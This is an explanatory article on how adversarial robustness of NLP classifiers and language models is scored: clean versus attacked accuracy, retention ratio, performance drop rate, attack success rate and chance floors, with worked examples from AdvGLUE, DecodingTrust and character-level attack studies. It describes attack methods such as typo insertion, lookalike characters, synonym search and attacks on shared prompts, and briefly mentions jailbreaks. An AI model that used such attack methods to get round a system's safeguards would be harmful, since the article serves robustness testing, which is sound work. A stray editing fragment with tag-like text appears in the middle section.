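# Adversarial robustness scores in NLP: normalising by clean performance and choosing chance baselines

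## What a text robustness test measures

Many systems for natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language, take in a text and return a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers judge such a system by counting how often it returns the right label on test data, a collection of texts whose right labels are known. A robustness test repeats the count after a tester has altered the texts in ways that should not matter to a reader, such as making a typing slip, swapping in a synonym or adding a stray web address. Security researchers run these tests because an attacker can choose whichever alteration does the most harm. Others run them because ordinary users mistype.

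### One sentence on its way to a score

*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates different alterations using the sentence "His quiet and straightforward demeanor was rare then and would be today". The sentence praises somebody, so we can suppose that its correct label is "positive". To test a large language model on it, the tester adds an instruction. In *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), which describes a testing platform of that name from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, the instruction is to label the sentence's sentiment and answer with exactly one word, "positive" or "negative". A program then looks for that word in the reply and compares it with the stored label. Accuracy is the share of matches over the whole test set, and accuracy on unaltered text is the clean score, s0.

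The tester then changes "rare" to "rarw", a one-key typo, and repeats the test with the same instruction, label and comparison. The attacked score, a, is the share of altered texts for which the system's answer matches the label. If a system labels 900 of 1,000 clean sentences correctly and 720 of the altered versions, its clean score, s0, is 90% and a is 72%. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the difference a − s0, here −18 points.

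A reply that contains neither permitted word counts as an error. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tracked such replies separately. Under its most detailed system prompt, they made up 2.62% of GPT-3.5's answers on clean text and 9.82% on attacked text, while GPT-4 often called a sentence neutral, which was not a permitted answer. Both models are now outdated, but this scoring rule is still used, so a score on attacked text reflects both misjudgements and failures to answer in the required form.

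These tests assume label preservation, meaning that the altered text still deserves the original's label. "Rarw" meets this condition easily, but some other changes do not. aiXamine's documentation page *Decoding Trust* describes a test that restyles film-review sentences. It shows an original containing "wo n't not like roger" beside a poetic version containing "won't like roger", which removes the double negative and reverses the opinion. A system that changes its answer to match is correct, but the test marks it wrong. If one in ten altered sentences has changed label in this way, a system that classifies every sentence correctly scores 90% on a two-label test, and the tester attributes the missing ten points to fragility.

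An unfiltered attack does well if one in ten of its texts is valid. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, an attacked version of GLUE, a standard collection of English-understanding tasks, and had people check the texts that the attack programs generated. Around 90% of the texts had changed meaning or misled the human annotators as well. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about a tenth of them. For the final benchmark, the team discarded texts in which a word-level attack had altered more than 15% of the words, then filtered the rest by hand.

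### How the tester picks the change

Robustness tests change text at three levels. Character-level changes misspell words, insert or remove spaces, or swap letters for lookalikes ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"). Word-level changes replace a word with a synonym or another plausible word. Sentence-level changes paraphrase the whole text, rearrange its syntax, or append irrelevant text to distract the system.

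Size matters less than the way the tester chooses. In a fixed-rate perturbation a program alters the text at random, at a set rate, without looking at the system's answers. The keyboard slips of Zhang and colleagues are of this kind: their changes are non-adversarial and imitate noise that a system might meet in ordinary use. (A rate needs a unit. "10%" can mean one character in ten or one text in ten, and the probability p in their training experiments is the chance that the program alters an example at all.)

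A search attack tries many alterations and keeps one that makes the system fail. TextFooler, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues used, ranks the words of a sentence by importance. It then swaps the important ones for synonyms, which it finds by comparing word embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways. In the sample sentence, it might replace "rare" with "scarce" and then "uncommon" until the answer changes.

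These two procedures can give very different scores for the same system. Suppose any random alteration has a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one. A test that draws one alteration per sentence then turns about 5% of the system's right answers wrong. A search that makes fifty independent tries per sentence leaves a right answer unchanged with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it turns about 92% of them wrong. Real tries overlap, so the gap is probably smaller, but a fixed-rate score still estimates typical damage, while a search score comes closer to the worst damage possible.

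Many published scores come from texts that benchmark builders found once, by searching against stand-in models, and stored for others to use. Wang and colleagues searched against BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the late 2010s, and kept only the examples that fooled all their stand-ins. *DecodingTrust* repeated the search against three open chat models from 2023 (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna) and called the result AdvGLUE++. Testing a current model on these sets shows how it handles sentences that fooled older models, but doesn't search for that model's own weak points.

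Testers also choose which part of the input to attack. The attacks described so far change each example separately, but a language model also reads an instruction, which is the same for every example in the dataset. A tester can attack this shared prompt instead, so that one change affects all the answers. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that uses attacks to study weaknesses associated with prompts. Even a rewording meant to help can lower a model's score. When *DecodingTrust* replaced its basic task description with a more instructive one, GPT-3.5's clean score at spotting duplicate questions fell from 85.43% to 61.06%.

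The two targets give different numbers even when the list of possible changes is equally long. Write h(i, j) = 1 if the system labels sentence i correctly under change j, and 0 if it does not. For n sentences,

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ h(i, j) ≤ minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ h(i, j).

A tester can pick the most harmful change for each sentence separately or apply the single most harmful change to every sentence. If one change breaks half of the sentences and another breaks the other half, picking per sentence lowers the score to 0%, while the worst shared change leaves it at 50%.

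### What an attacked score leaves out

The aiXamine documentation defines the platform's AdvGLUE++ score for SST-2 as the fraction of perturbed sentences that the model labels correctly. SST-2 is GLUE's sentiment task, which uses sentences from film reviews and two labels. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for twenty leading models, from 66.37% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to 86.22% for the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

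On a task with two labels, a coin flip scores about 50% on both clean and attacked text, because it ignores the text. The small model's 66% is therefore about sixteen points above chance. How much accuracy it lost to the attack depends on its clean score, which the definition does not include. The loss would be severe if the model started at 95% but slight if it started at 70%.

The page aiXamine's *Adversarial Robustness* lists only AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and the AdvGLUE sentiment test, described in aiXamine's *SST2*, counts correct labels only on attacked sentences. Deniz and colleagues call AdvGLUE "clean conditions" in the 2026 paper, but every text in it is adversarial. In the restyling test, however, the program first asks the model about the original sentences and then restyles only those the model got right, according to aiXamine's *Decoding Trust*. The platform therefore measures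 clean accuracy on SST-2, although neither the definition of the restyling score nor its leaderboard gives the figure. A reader might be able to work it out from aiXamine's full table of results, which is included in a model's report.

The published numbers give a lower bound on Qwen3.5-4B's clean score on SST-2. The restyling test has 9,592 samples, which fits 872 sentences in eleven versions each, one original and ten rewrites, and the leaderboard's percentages look like fractions of 872. The model's best column is 87.73%, or 765 sentences. If the program ran as documented, the model must have labelled at least those 765 originals correctly, so its clean score was 87.7% or higher. That makes the 66% look like real damage. The comparison is still rough because AdvGLUE++ draws on the same pool of sentences but need not use them in equal numbers. A proper clean score comes from the unaltered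 versions of exactly the texts that the tester attacked.

In the 2026 leaderboard, all twenty models score between 41.91% and 57.72% on the AdvGLUE++ version of RTE, a yes-or-no task about whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing, with an expected score of 50%, would rank eighth. The same models score 78% to 96% on RTE in the older AdvGLUE. The newer attacks may reduce all these models to guessing, or many of the altered sentence pairs may no longer match their labels. The attacked scores are consistent with both explanations.

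The main finding of Deniz and colleagues in that paper has a similar gap. They report that one kind of distillation (training a model to imitate the output of a stronger one) cut the adversarial robustness of Llama3.1-8B from 56.9 to 2.6, and they attribute this to brittle decision boundaries. But the robustness score averages ten subsets, eight with two labels and two with three, so random answers in the permitted form would score about 46.7, far above 2.6. The distilled model also scored only 10.0 on the restyled reviews, which nobody had optimised to fool a model. Brittle boundaries could produce these scores, but so could a model that rarely replies with one of the permitted words, even to clean text. They also show that the model's internal representations moved a long way from those of the original, but either explanation could involve such a change. A matched clean score would help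 considerably in distinguishing between them.

The coin's score is an example of a floor, c, which is the score that a stated predictor earns without using the input. A predictor that picks among k labels with equal probability has an expected accuracy of 1/k, and other predictors give other floors. A model can score below the floor. *DecodingTrust* measured 23.14% accuracy for GPT-4 on identifying duplicate questions, again with two labels, using texts generated by attacking Alpaca. This is less than half of a coin's expected score, because the search had selected texts that push a model towards the wrong answer.

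The same study reported clean scores on the original versions of its AdvGLUE texts, so its old GPT-4 results can be used in calculations. MNLI is a three-label task in which the system decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, 2023 | Clean score s0 | Attacked score a | Floor c, equal guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two labels) | 87.40% | 69.92% | 50% |
| MNLI (three labels) | 83.02% | 69.97% | 33.3% |

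GPT-4's attacked scores on the two tasks are level. But on sentiment it lost 17.5 points and finished 19.9 above the floor, while on MNLI it lost 13.1 and finished 36.6 above. The retention ratio, a divided by s0, adjusts for the different clean scores but does not account for the floor. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires the clean score, the attacked score and the floor.

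## Dividing the attacked score by the clean score

Researchers usually combine the clean score s0 and the attacked score a in one of three ways. The absolute drop, s0 − a, is the number of points the system loses. The retention ratio, a/s0, is the share of the clean score that remains under attack. The performance drop rate (PDR), 1 − a/s0, is the share lost.

### Points lost and share kept

Suppose an attack lowers system A's accuracy from 90% to 60% and system B's from 60% to 35%. A looks more fragile if we compare the drops, because it loses 30 points and B loses 25. But A keeps 67% of its clean score while B keeps only 58%, so B looks more fragile by the ratio.

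The drop and PDR rank A and B differently because the drop equals s0 × PDR, where s0 is the clean score. A's clean score is 1.5 times B's and its PDR is 0.8 times B's, so its drop is 1.2 times as large. A system that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points, while one that starts higher can lose more. Someone running a spam filter needs the drop to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect in 1,000 attacked messages. Someone comparing an easy task with a hard one probably wants PDR, which adjusts for the starting level.

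Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, argued for the relative measure in machine translation. French is easier than Czech to translate into English, so its scores start higher and an attack tends to remove more points, but the larger drop doesn't mean the attack is more effective on French. They scored translations with chrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference in short runs of characters. One of their systems, now long outdated, scored 57.49 from French and 45.68 from Czech. An attack that replaced words cut these scores by nearly the same percentage, 25.59% for French and 25.38% for Czech, though the drop in points was about 14.7 for French and 11.6 for Czech. The conversion to points is rough because they define the decrease for single sentences.

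Published wording often doesn't specify whether a drop in score is absolute or relative to the clean score. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines "accuracy drop" as a difference that can be absolute or a percentage, and gives a drop of 20% as its example. From a clean score of 90%, a 20% drop leaves 70% if it is absolute and 72% if it is relative. From 40%, it leaves 20% or 32%.

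### From VIPER to PDR

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, used the retention ratio to plot results for four language tasks on one chart. Their program VIPER ("visual perturber") applies a fixed-rate perturbation in which each character has probability p of being replaced by one that looks similar. For the main chart, it used characters whose official descriptions name the same letter, such as "à" for "a".

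The four tasks had four different measures, one of them accuracy. Micro-F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart. Edit distance is the number of single-symbol changes that would turn the system's output into the right one. Since a low edit distance is good, the team used its inverse. They then divided each score by its value on clean text:

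s*(p) = s(p)/s(0).

| Task | Score | Damage that Eger and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Turning spelling into pronunciation | 1/edit distance | 40% lost at p = 0.1 |
| Grouping words into phrases (chunking) | Micro-F1 | Worse than part-of-speech tagging |
| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on (part-of-speech tagging) | Accuracy | Over 40% lost at p = 0.4 |
| Detecting toxic comments | AUROC | 30% lost, but only at p = 0.9 |

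Eger and colleagues tentatively concluded that tasks on single characters suffer most and tasks on whole sentences least. They warned that the lowest score a system can fall to may depend on the measure and the number of labels. For example, a classifier that always predicts the majority class has an AUROC of 0.5.

The warning applies to their own ranking. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a toxicity detector that the attack reduces to guessing still keeps at least half of its clean score. The pronunciation task is scored by the inverse of edit distance, which depends on the number of errors and can therefore fall much faster than accuracy. If a tagger's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, it keeps 97% of its clean accuracy, but its error rate rises from 5% to 8%, so the inverse of its error rate falls to 63% of its clean value. These two tasks are at opposite ends of the ranking, and their scores behave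 least like accuracy, so the chart is weak evidence about which kind of task is more fragile.

A year later Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, applied the same ratio to RoBERTa. They assembled ten character-level attacks, including shuffling the letters of a word, inserting symbols ("at:ta:ck:s"), deleting vowels, imitating typing errors and swapping in lookalike characters. They ran the attacks at p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where p sets the share of words to alter and, for some attacks, how heavily to alter each word. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging (17 tags), language inference (three labels, like MNLI) and toxic comment detection.

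Inserted symbols and lookalikes lowered scores the most. The mildest attack, which respelled words by their sound, never lowered a score by more than about a tenth of its clean value. The scores under the lookalike attack are now only of historical interest, but they illustrate how the ratio behaves on three tasks.

| RoBERTa, lookalike characters | Clean | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Ratio at p = 0.8 |
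|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, accuracy | 96.65% | 80.52% | 48.14% | 22.44% | 0.23 |
| Inference, accuracy | 90.41% | 53.07% | 35.26% | 34.37% | 0.38 |
| Toxic comments, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

(The paper's overview of its datasets gives the clean tagging score as 96.95%, which changes the ratio only in the third decimal place.)

Toxic comment detection has the highest ratio, although its AUROC of 0.48 under attack is slightly worse than guessing, which means the detector had lost all its ability to tell toxic comments from others. Eger and Benz knew about this problem and drew a red line across each chart at the level of guessing, which they put at about 16% accuracy for tagging, 33% for inference and an AUROC of 0.5 for toxic comments. The line helps readers interpret the charts, but s* does not account for guessing.

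The name PDR comes from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked the shared prompt. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) applies PDR to accuracy and to the rate at which a model rejects jailbreaks, prompts that try to make it break its own rules. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies it to ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between texts. Research on code-writing models uses the name Robust Drop, from *ReCode* (2022). *CodeFort* (2024) reports Robust Drop for models with extra robustness training.

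The details of the formula vary. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) explicitly adopts PDR in place of absolute differences, and defines it using the number of correct answers on perturbed data divided by the number on clean data. Because these are counts, PDR equals 1 − a/s0 only if the two datasets are the same size. If a tester makes ten altered versions of each sentence, the tester first has to convert the counts to averages.

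Computing PDR separately for each example causes more trouble. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an example whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Its PDR is −7, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives only 0.875. PDR is undefined for an example with a clean score of 0 and a positive attacked score.

Suppose a test set consists of only that rise and that fall. The total score is 0.9 both before and after the attack, so a PDR computed from the totals is 0, but the average of the two PDRs is −3.06, which looks like an enormous improvement. Michel and colleagues count every gain as zero, which would make the average 0.44. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* takes the absolute value of PDR when it combines several measures into a risk score, so a gain there counts as instability. Using the totals avoids extreme averages but lets gains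 and losses cancel out.

### When attack success rate equals PDR

Studies of search attacks often report the attack success rate (ASR) instead. Suppose the tester attacks only the examples that the system answered correctly, and counts a success whenever the answer becomes wrong. Out of N examples, the system answered N·s0 correctly. The attack breaks a share ASR of these, which leaves N·s0·(1 − ASR) right answers. The remaining examples were wrong already, and nobody attacks them. Dividing by N gives

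a = s0(1 − ASR), and therefore ASR = 1 − a/s0 = PDR.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, state the first of these equations for image classifiers, but it does not depend on the inputs being images. If a system labels 900 of 1,000 clean sentences correctly and 720 after such an attack, the attack has made 180 of the 900 correct labels wrong, so ASR and PDR are both 20%.

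The two part ways when the tester alters every text, as in a fixed-rate test or an attack on a shared prompt. Some wrong answers then become right by luck. Let f be the share of right answers that become wrong and g the share of wrong answers that become right. Then

a = s0(1 − f) + (1 − s0)g,

PDR = f − g(1 − s0)/s0.

ASR, counted over the right answers, equals f, so PDR is lower than ASR whenever g is above zero. Take f = 25% and g = 45%. With a clean score of 90%, the attacked score is 72% and PDR is 20%, although the perturbation turned a quarter of the right answers wrong. With a clean score of 60%, the attacked score is 63% and PDR is −5%, so the system appears to benefit from the attack.

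Negative values occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues report an average PDR of −0.03 for GPT-4, now an old model, on the inference task MNLI. Lucky repairs help weak systems most, because the factor (1 − s0)/s0 is 0.11 at a clean score of 90% but 0.67 at 60%. They also happen easily on a two-label task, where any change to a wrong answer makes it right.

*ReCode* has a second measure, Robust Relative. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) explains that it counts changes in both directions, because a model that solves a problem only with a perturbed prompt isn't stable either. The share of all examples that change is s0·f + (1 − s0)g. This is 27% for the system that started at 90% and 33% for the one that started at 60%, even though the second system's score moved by only three points.

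text's absence of one, so none is used.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Computing ASR only on examples the system gets right without an attack separates the strength of the attack from the errors the system makes anyway. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this reason for the restriction, and so do Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*. However, an earlier passage in the paper by Meng and colleagues defines the rate over "all test examples", which is a different measure.

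*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) prints a formula that can also mislead. For each example, it divides an indicator that the attacked answer is wrong by an indicator that the clean answer is right, and then sums the results. This divides by zero for any example the system got wrong on clean text. The formula makes sense if the sum covers only the examples answered correctly on clean text and is then divided by their number. If a reader instead sums the numerators and denominators separately over the whole test set, the clean errors get into the numerator.

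The table compares four possible counts for a system that answers 900 of 1,000 clean examples correctly. One attack leaves 720 correct answers, and the other has no effect.

| What the tester counts | Attack that breaks 180 answers | Attack with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers broken, over right answers | 20% | 0% |
| Right answers broken, over all examples | 18% | 0% |
| All wrong answers, over all examples | 28% | 10% |
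| All wrong answers, over right answers on clean text | 31% | 11% |

Only the 20% equals PDR. The 18% is the absolute drop, which makes weak systems look safe. If a system answers 60% of clean examples correctly, even a perfect attack cannot score above 60%. The 28% is 1 − a, so it counts every mistake the system was already making as a success for the attack.

The definition of a successful attack also needs stating. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three from earlier work: the attack changes the system's answer, makes it differ from the true label of the altered input, or makes it differ from the true label of the original. These definitions give nearly the same results when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. They give different results when an alteration reverses the meaning, as the poetic restyling of a film review did. If the system's answer matches the new meaning,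 the attack succeeds under the third definition but fails under the second.

### A guessing model with a perfect ratio

The main objection to the retention ratio is that it gives a perfect score to a model that has learned nothing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, used the ratio to measure how well image classifiers withstand noise, blur and deliberate attacks. They pointed out that an untrained model with random outputs has the same accuracy on clean and corrupted images, so its ratio is 1. On their test, with 100 kinds of image, such a model would be right about 1% of the time, yet it would score higher than any trained model that loses accuracy on corrupted images.

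Switching from PDR to ASR stops only some guessing models from looking robust. A model that flips a fresh coin for each text on a balanced two-label task has s0 = 50%, f = 50% and g = 50%. Its attacked score is still 50%, so its PDR is 0, but its ASR is 50% because half of its right answers change. A model that always gives the same label never changes an answer, so its PDR and ASR are both 0.

Laugros and colleagues kept the ratio, but before comparing it between two models, they checked that the models had comparable clean accuracies. This stops a model that guesses from beating a competent one. The precaution is sensible for testing several versions of one model on one dataset, as they did.

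They give no figure for "comparable", however, and modest gaps still matter. Their standard model had a clean accuracy of 73.3%, and a version with one form of robustness training had 69.4%. Both had a ratio of 0.78 on artificially brightened images, so the standard model got about 57% of those images right and the other about 54%. The two models tie on this ratio, although the standard model was more accurate on both the clean and the brightened images.

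The rule also doesn't account for chance performance. Two models with clean scores of 55% on a two-label task satisfy it, and if both fall to 52%, both get a ratio of 0.95, although random guessing would score 50%. Equal clean scores offer even less protection across tasks. A fall from 90% to 60% gives a ratio of 0.67 on any task, but it leaves a two-label classifier ten points above chance and a 17-tag tagger more than forty points above it. When clean scores differ widely, the rule excludes the very comparison that dividing by the clean score was meant to allow.

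### The denominator for a defended model

A defence adds two more scores, the defended system's score on clean text (σ0) and its score under attack (σ). A researcher can divide σ by σ0 or by s0, the undefended system's score on clean text.

Both papers by Eger and his co-authors divide by s0. They report the gain from a defence as

Δ = σ/s0 − a/s0 = (σ − a)/s0.

In the VIPER study, training on visually altered text raised the chunking score by 17 points at p = 0.5, where a point is one hundredth of the undefended clean score. Tagging gained 12 points, or about 20 when the researchers also gave the system representations of each character's appearance. Eger and Benz found average gains of 16 points for tagging, 20 for inference and 12 for toxic comments when they trained RoBERTa on the same attack it would face. When they trained it on all the other attacks instead, which is closer to what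 a real defender could do, the gains were 4, 10 and 9 points respectively.

(One published grid of their tagging results doesn't follow the formula. Its largest entry is 62.81, which is 80.96 − 18.15, the plain difference between the defended and undefended scores. Dividing by the clean score of 96.65 gives 64.99.)

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) instead applies the defence in both the numerator and the denominator of its PDR, so each defended model is compared with its own clean score. The paper reports a negligible difference between defended and undefended models on clean instructions, so the choice of denominator hardly matters there. It matters somewhat more in the Zéroe experiments. The table uses models that Eger and Benz trained on one attack and tested on the same attack at p = 0.8.

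| Task and attack | s0 | σ0 | σ | σ/σ0 | σ/s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, inserted symbols | 96.65% | 95.04% | 80.96% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Inference, shuffled letters | 90.41% | 87.54% | 76.96% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Toxic comments, merged words | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

On tagging and inference, the defence slightly lowered clean accuracy. Dividing by σ0 leaves out that drop, so it gives a higher ratio than dividing by s0. On toxic comments, the extra training raised the clean score as well, and σ/s0 is above 1, so the defended detector did better on attacked text than the original did on clean text. Part of that gain doesn't come from resisting attacks, because Δ would be (0.98 − 0.93)/0.93, or about 5 points, even with no attack.

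The ratio σ/σ0 shows how much a defended system loses under attack relative to its own clean score. Dividing σ by s0, the undefended system's clean score, gives all defences for that system the same denominator, so they rank exactly as their raw attacked scores do. This makes s0 the safer denominator for choosing between defences, since a defence cannot improve its ratio by lowering its own clean score.

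Dividing by the undefended classifier's clean score, s0, is not a complete safeguard. If a defence makes a two-label classifier with a clean score of 90% answer at random, its σ/σ0 is 1, the same perfect ratio as the guessing model's. Its σ/s0 is lower, at 50/90, or 0.56. But if a search attack had driven the undefended classifier down to 40%, the ratio without the defence was only 0.44, so Δ is an improvement of 11 points even though the defence ruined the classifier. A reader can detect this only if the researchers also publish σ0, as Eger and Benz do in their detailed tables.

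## What guessing scores on each task

Readers need to know what guessing would score on a task to recognise when a defence has reduced a classifier to guessing. That score depends on the number of labels, how often each label is correct, the metric and the guessing strategy.

### Three ways to guess a label

Suppose label i is correct for a share πᵢ of the test texts, and a predictor that ignores the text gives label i at a rate qᵢ. Its answers have no connection with the texts, so it correctly gives label i in a share πᵢqᵢ of all cases. Its expected accuracy is the sum over the labels,

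Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ.

If the predictor gives all k labels equally often, every qᵢ is 1/k and the sum is 1/k, however uneven the label shares are. This uniform floor is the score for a system that has only the list of permitted answers.

If the predictor gives each label as often as that label is correct, qᵢ equals πᵢ and the expected accuracy is Σᵢ πᵢ², the matching floor. This is the expected accuracy of a system that, after an attack, still gives each label in the right proportion but assigns labels to texts at random.

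A predictor that always gives the most frequent label has an accuracy equal to the largest πᵢ, the majority floor. No predictor that ignores the text can have a higher expected accuracy, because Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ is a weighted average of the label shares and cannot exceed the largest of them. Testers looking for evidence that a system uses the text at all should compare its accuracy with this floor.

The three floors can lead to different conclusions about the same score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the GLUE tasks, also includes a small set of handmade sentence pairs for diagnosing inference systems. The correct label is "entailment" for 42% of the pairs, "neutral" for 35% and "contradiction" for 23%. The uniform floor is 33.3%, the matching floor 35.2% and the majority floor 42%. Two classifiers that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 32.7% and 36.4%,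 which the team called near chance. Both scores are close to the uniform and matching floors but well below the majority floor. The uniform floor seems the fairer comparison here, because the classifiers were trained on other datasets and could not know that "entailment" was the most common label in this one.

A predictor that ignores the text can also score below all three floors. One that always answers "contradiction" on these pairs earns 23%.

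### Floors for common test sets

The table gives accuracy floors for several test sets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the majority floors for MNLI and SNLI, an older three-label inference dataset. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives label shares for QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and MRPC, which asks whether two news sentences mean the same. The figures for SST-2 and WNLI, a small task about what pronouns refer to, come from Wang, Singh and colleagues. The tagging figures come from Eger and Benz.

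| Test data | Labels | Uniform floor | Matching floor | Majority floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, test set | 3 | 33.3% | about 33.4% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, development set | 3 | 33.3% | about 33.5% | 35.5% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| QQP, development set | 2 | 50% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| MRPC, development set | 2 | 50% | 56.8% | 68.4% |
| WNLI, test set | 2 | 50% | 54.5% | 65% |
| English part-of-speech tagging | 17 | 5.9% | 7% to 16% | about 16% |

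(The matching floor for tagging is a range because it depends on the shares of all 17 tags, while the published figure covers only the commonest. It can never be lower than the uniform floor or higher than the majority floor.)

The caption to the Zéroe study's charts calls the red lines "random guessing", but the tagging line matches the majority floor in the tagging row, not the uniform floor of 5.9%. Under the heaviest attack with inserted symbols, RoBERTa, now an old model, tagged 18.15% of words correctly. That is about two points above the majority floor but twelve above the uniform floor, so a reader who took "random guessing" literally would credit the model with much more remaining skill.

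Majority floors also vary between parts of the same dataset. On Add-one RTE, a two-label test about adding adjectives to nouns, Poliak and colleagues report a majority floor of 75.1% on the development set and 85.3% on the test set. WNLI has balanced training data, but 65% of its test pairs have the label "not entailment". *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* leaves WNLI out of its experiments because a trivial majority classifier is hard to beat on it. Label shares can also change when a dataset is attacked, because its builders discard many texts. It is safest to count the labels of only the texts that the tester scored.

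In a multiple-choice test, the uniform floor is one divided by the number of options. It is 25% for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, and 10% for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which has ten. The majority floor is the share of questions whose correct answer is in the most common position, so it changes if a tester reorders the options. For yes-or-no questions, such as those in the reading test BoolQ, the uniform floor is 50% and the majority floor is the share of questions with the more common answer.

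### Floors for other measures

The floor for AUROC is 0.5, whatever the label shares are.

For two-label tasks, *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general baseline chosen from a family of simple guessers. Each guesser marks a random sample of the texts as positive and the rest as negative, and the baseline is the one with the best expected score on the chosen measure. If P of M texts are positive and a guesser marks G texts as positive, then on average P·G/M of those G texts are actually positive.

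The floor for the Matthews correlation is 0. GLUE uses this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, for CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical. Its numerator simplifies to M·TP − P·G, where TP is the number of positive texts that the guesser marked as positive. The guesser's expected TP is P·G/M, so the expected numerator is zero. If the guesser gives every text the same label, the denominator is also zero and the correlation is undefined, but testers usually record it as 0.

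A system that guesses has an expected Cohen's kappa of 0, regardless of which labels it prefers, because kappa corrects for the system's own answer rates. It subtracts Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ from the accuracy, using those rates as the qᵢ, and divides the result by 1 − Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ.

F1 has no such fixed floor. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "positive" answers that are right, and recall, the share of positive texts that the system finds. If a share π of the texts is positive and a guesser marks a share q as positive, its expected precision is π and its expected recall is q. Its expected F1 is

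2πq/(π + q).

Expected F1 rises with q, the probability of guessing "positive", so the best guesser always answers "positive" and scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of positive examples. On MRPC, where 68.4% of the development pairs are positive, that gives an F1 of 0.812. Van de Bijl and colleagues open their paper by asking what an F1 of 0.8 means. On MRPC, a model with that score does slightly worse than always answering "positive".

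Accuracy and F1 can also favour opposite guesses. On QQP, always answering "not duplicate" gives 63.2% accuracy but finds no duplicates, so testers usually record its F1 as 0. Always answering "duplicate" gives an F1 of 53.8% but only 36.8% accuracy. GLUE averages the two measures for its overall score. Averaging the higher accuracy and the higher F1 gives 58.5%, but no single guessing strategy has an expected score that high. The floor for a combined score has to come from one strategy, and the best one marks about 65% of the pairs as duplicates at random and averages 46.5%.

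Some tests ask for free text and score it by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a stored one. A fixed guess then scores the share of questions for which it is the stored answer. This is usually close to zero, but it can be much higher if the system may abstain. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, includes questions that the passage does not answer, and the correct response to these is to give no answer. A system that always abstains therefore gets an exact-match score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. If they make up half of the test, the floor is 50%. Always abstaining gets the same score on the word-overlap version of F1 that testers report alongside exact match, because an empty answer gets full credit if the stored answer is also empty and none otherwise.

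An attack can push a system's score towards what it would get by always abstaining. If damaged text makes the system abstain more often, it gets more answerable questions wrong but more unanswerable ones right. Testers should therefore report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

### Floors that a tester has to measure

Label counts give the score of a predictor that sees no text. Many tasks give a system two texts, one of which may reveal the answer on its own. In language inference, for example, a system judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the premises. Its score is a measured floor for testing whether a system compares the two sentences.

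Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%, and 53.9% on MNLI. They traced these scores to the crowd workers who wrote a hypothesis for each label under a given premise, many of whom used the same shortcuts. One was negation, which made words such as "nobody" and "never" strong signs of contradiction. For example, the hypothesis written to contradict "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" was that she is not taking money for her sticks. Added purposes or causes pointed to "neutral". Length also helped, because half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks were neutral.

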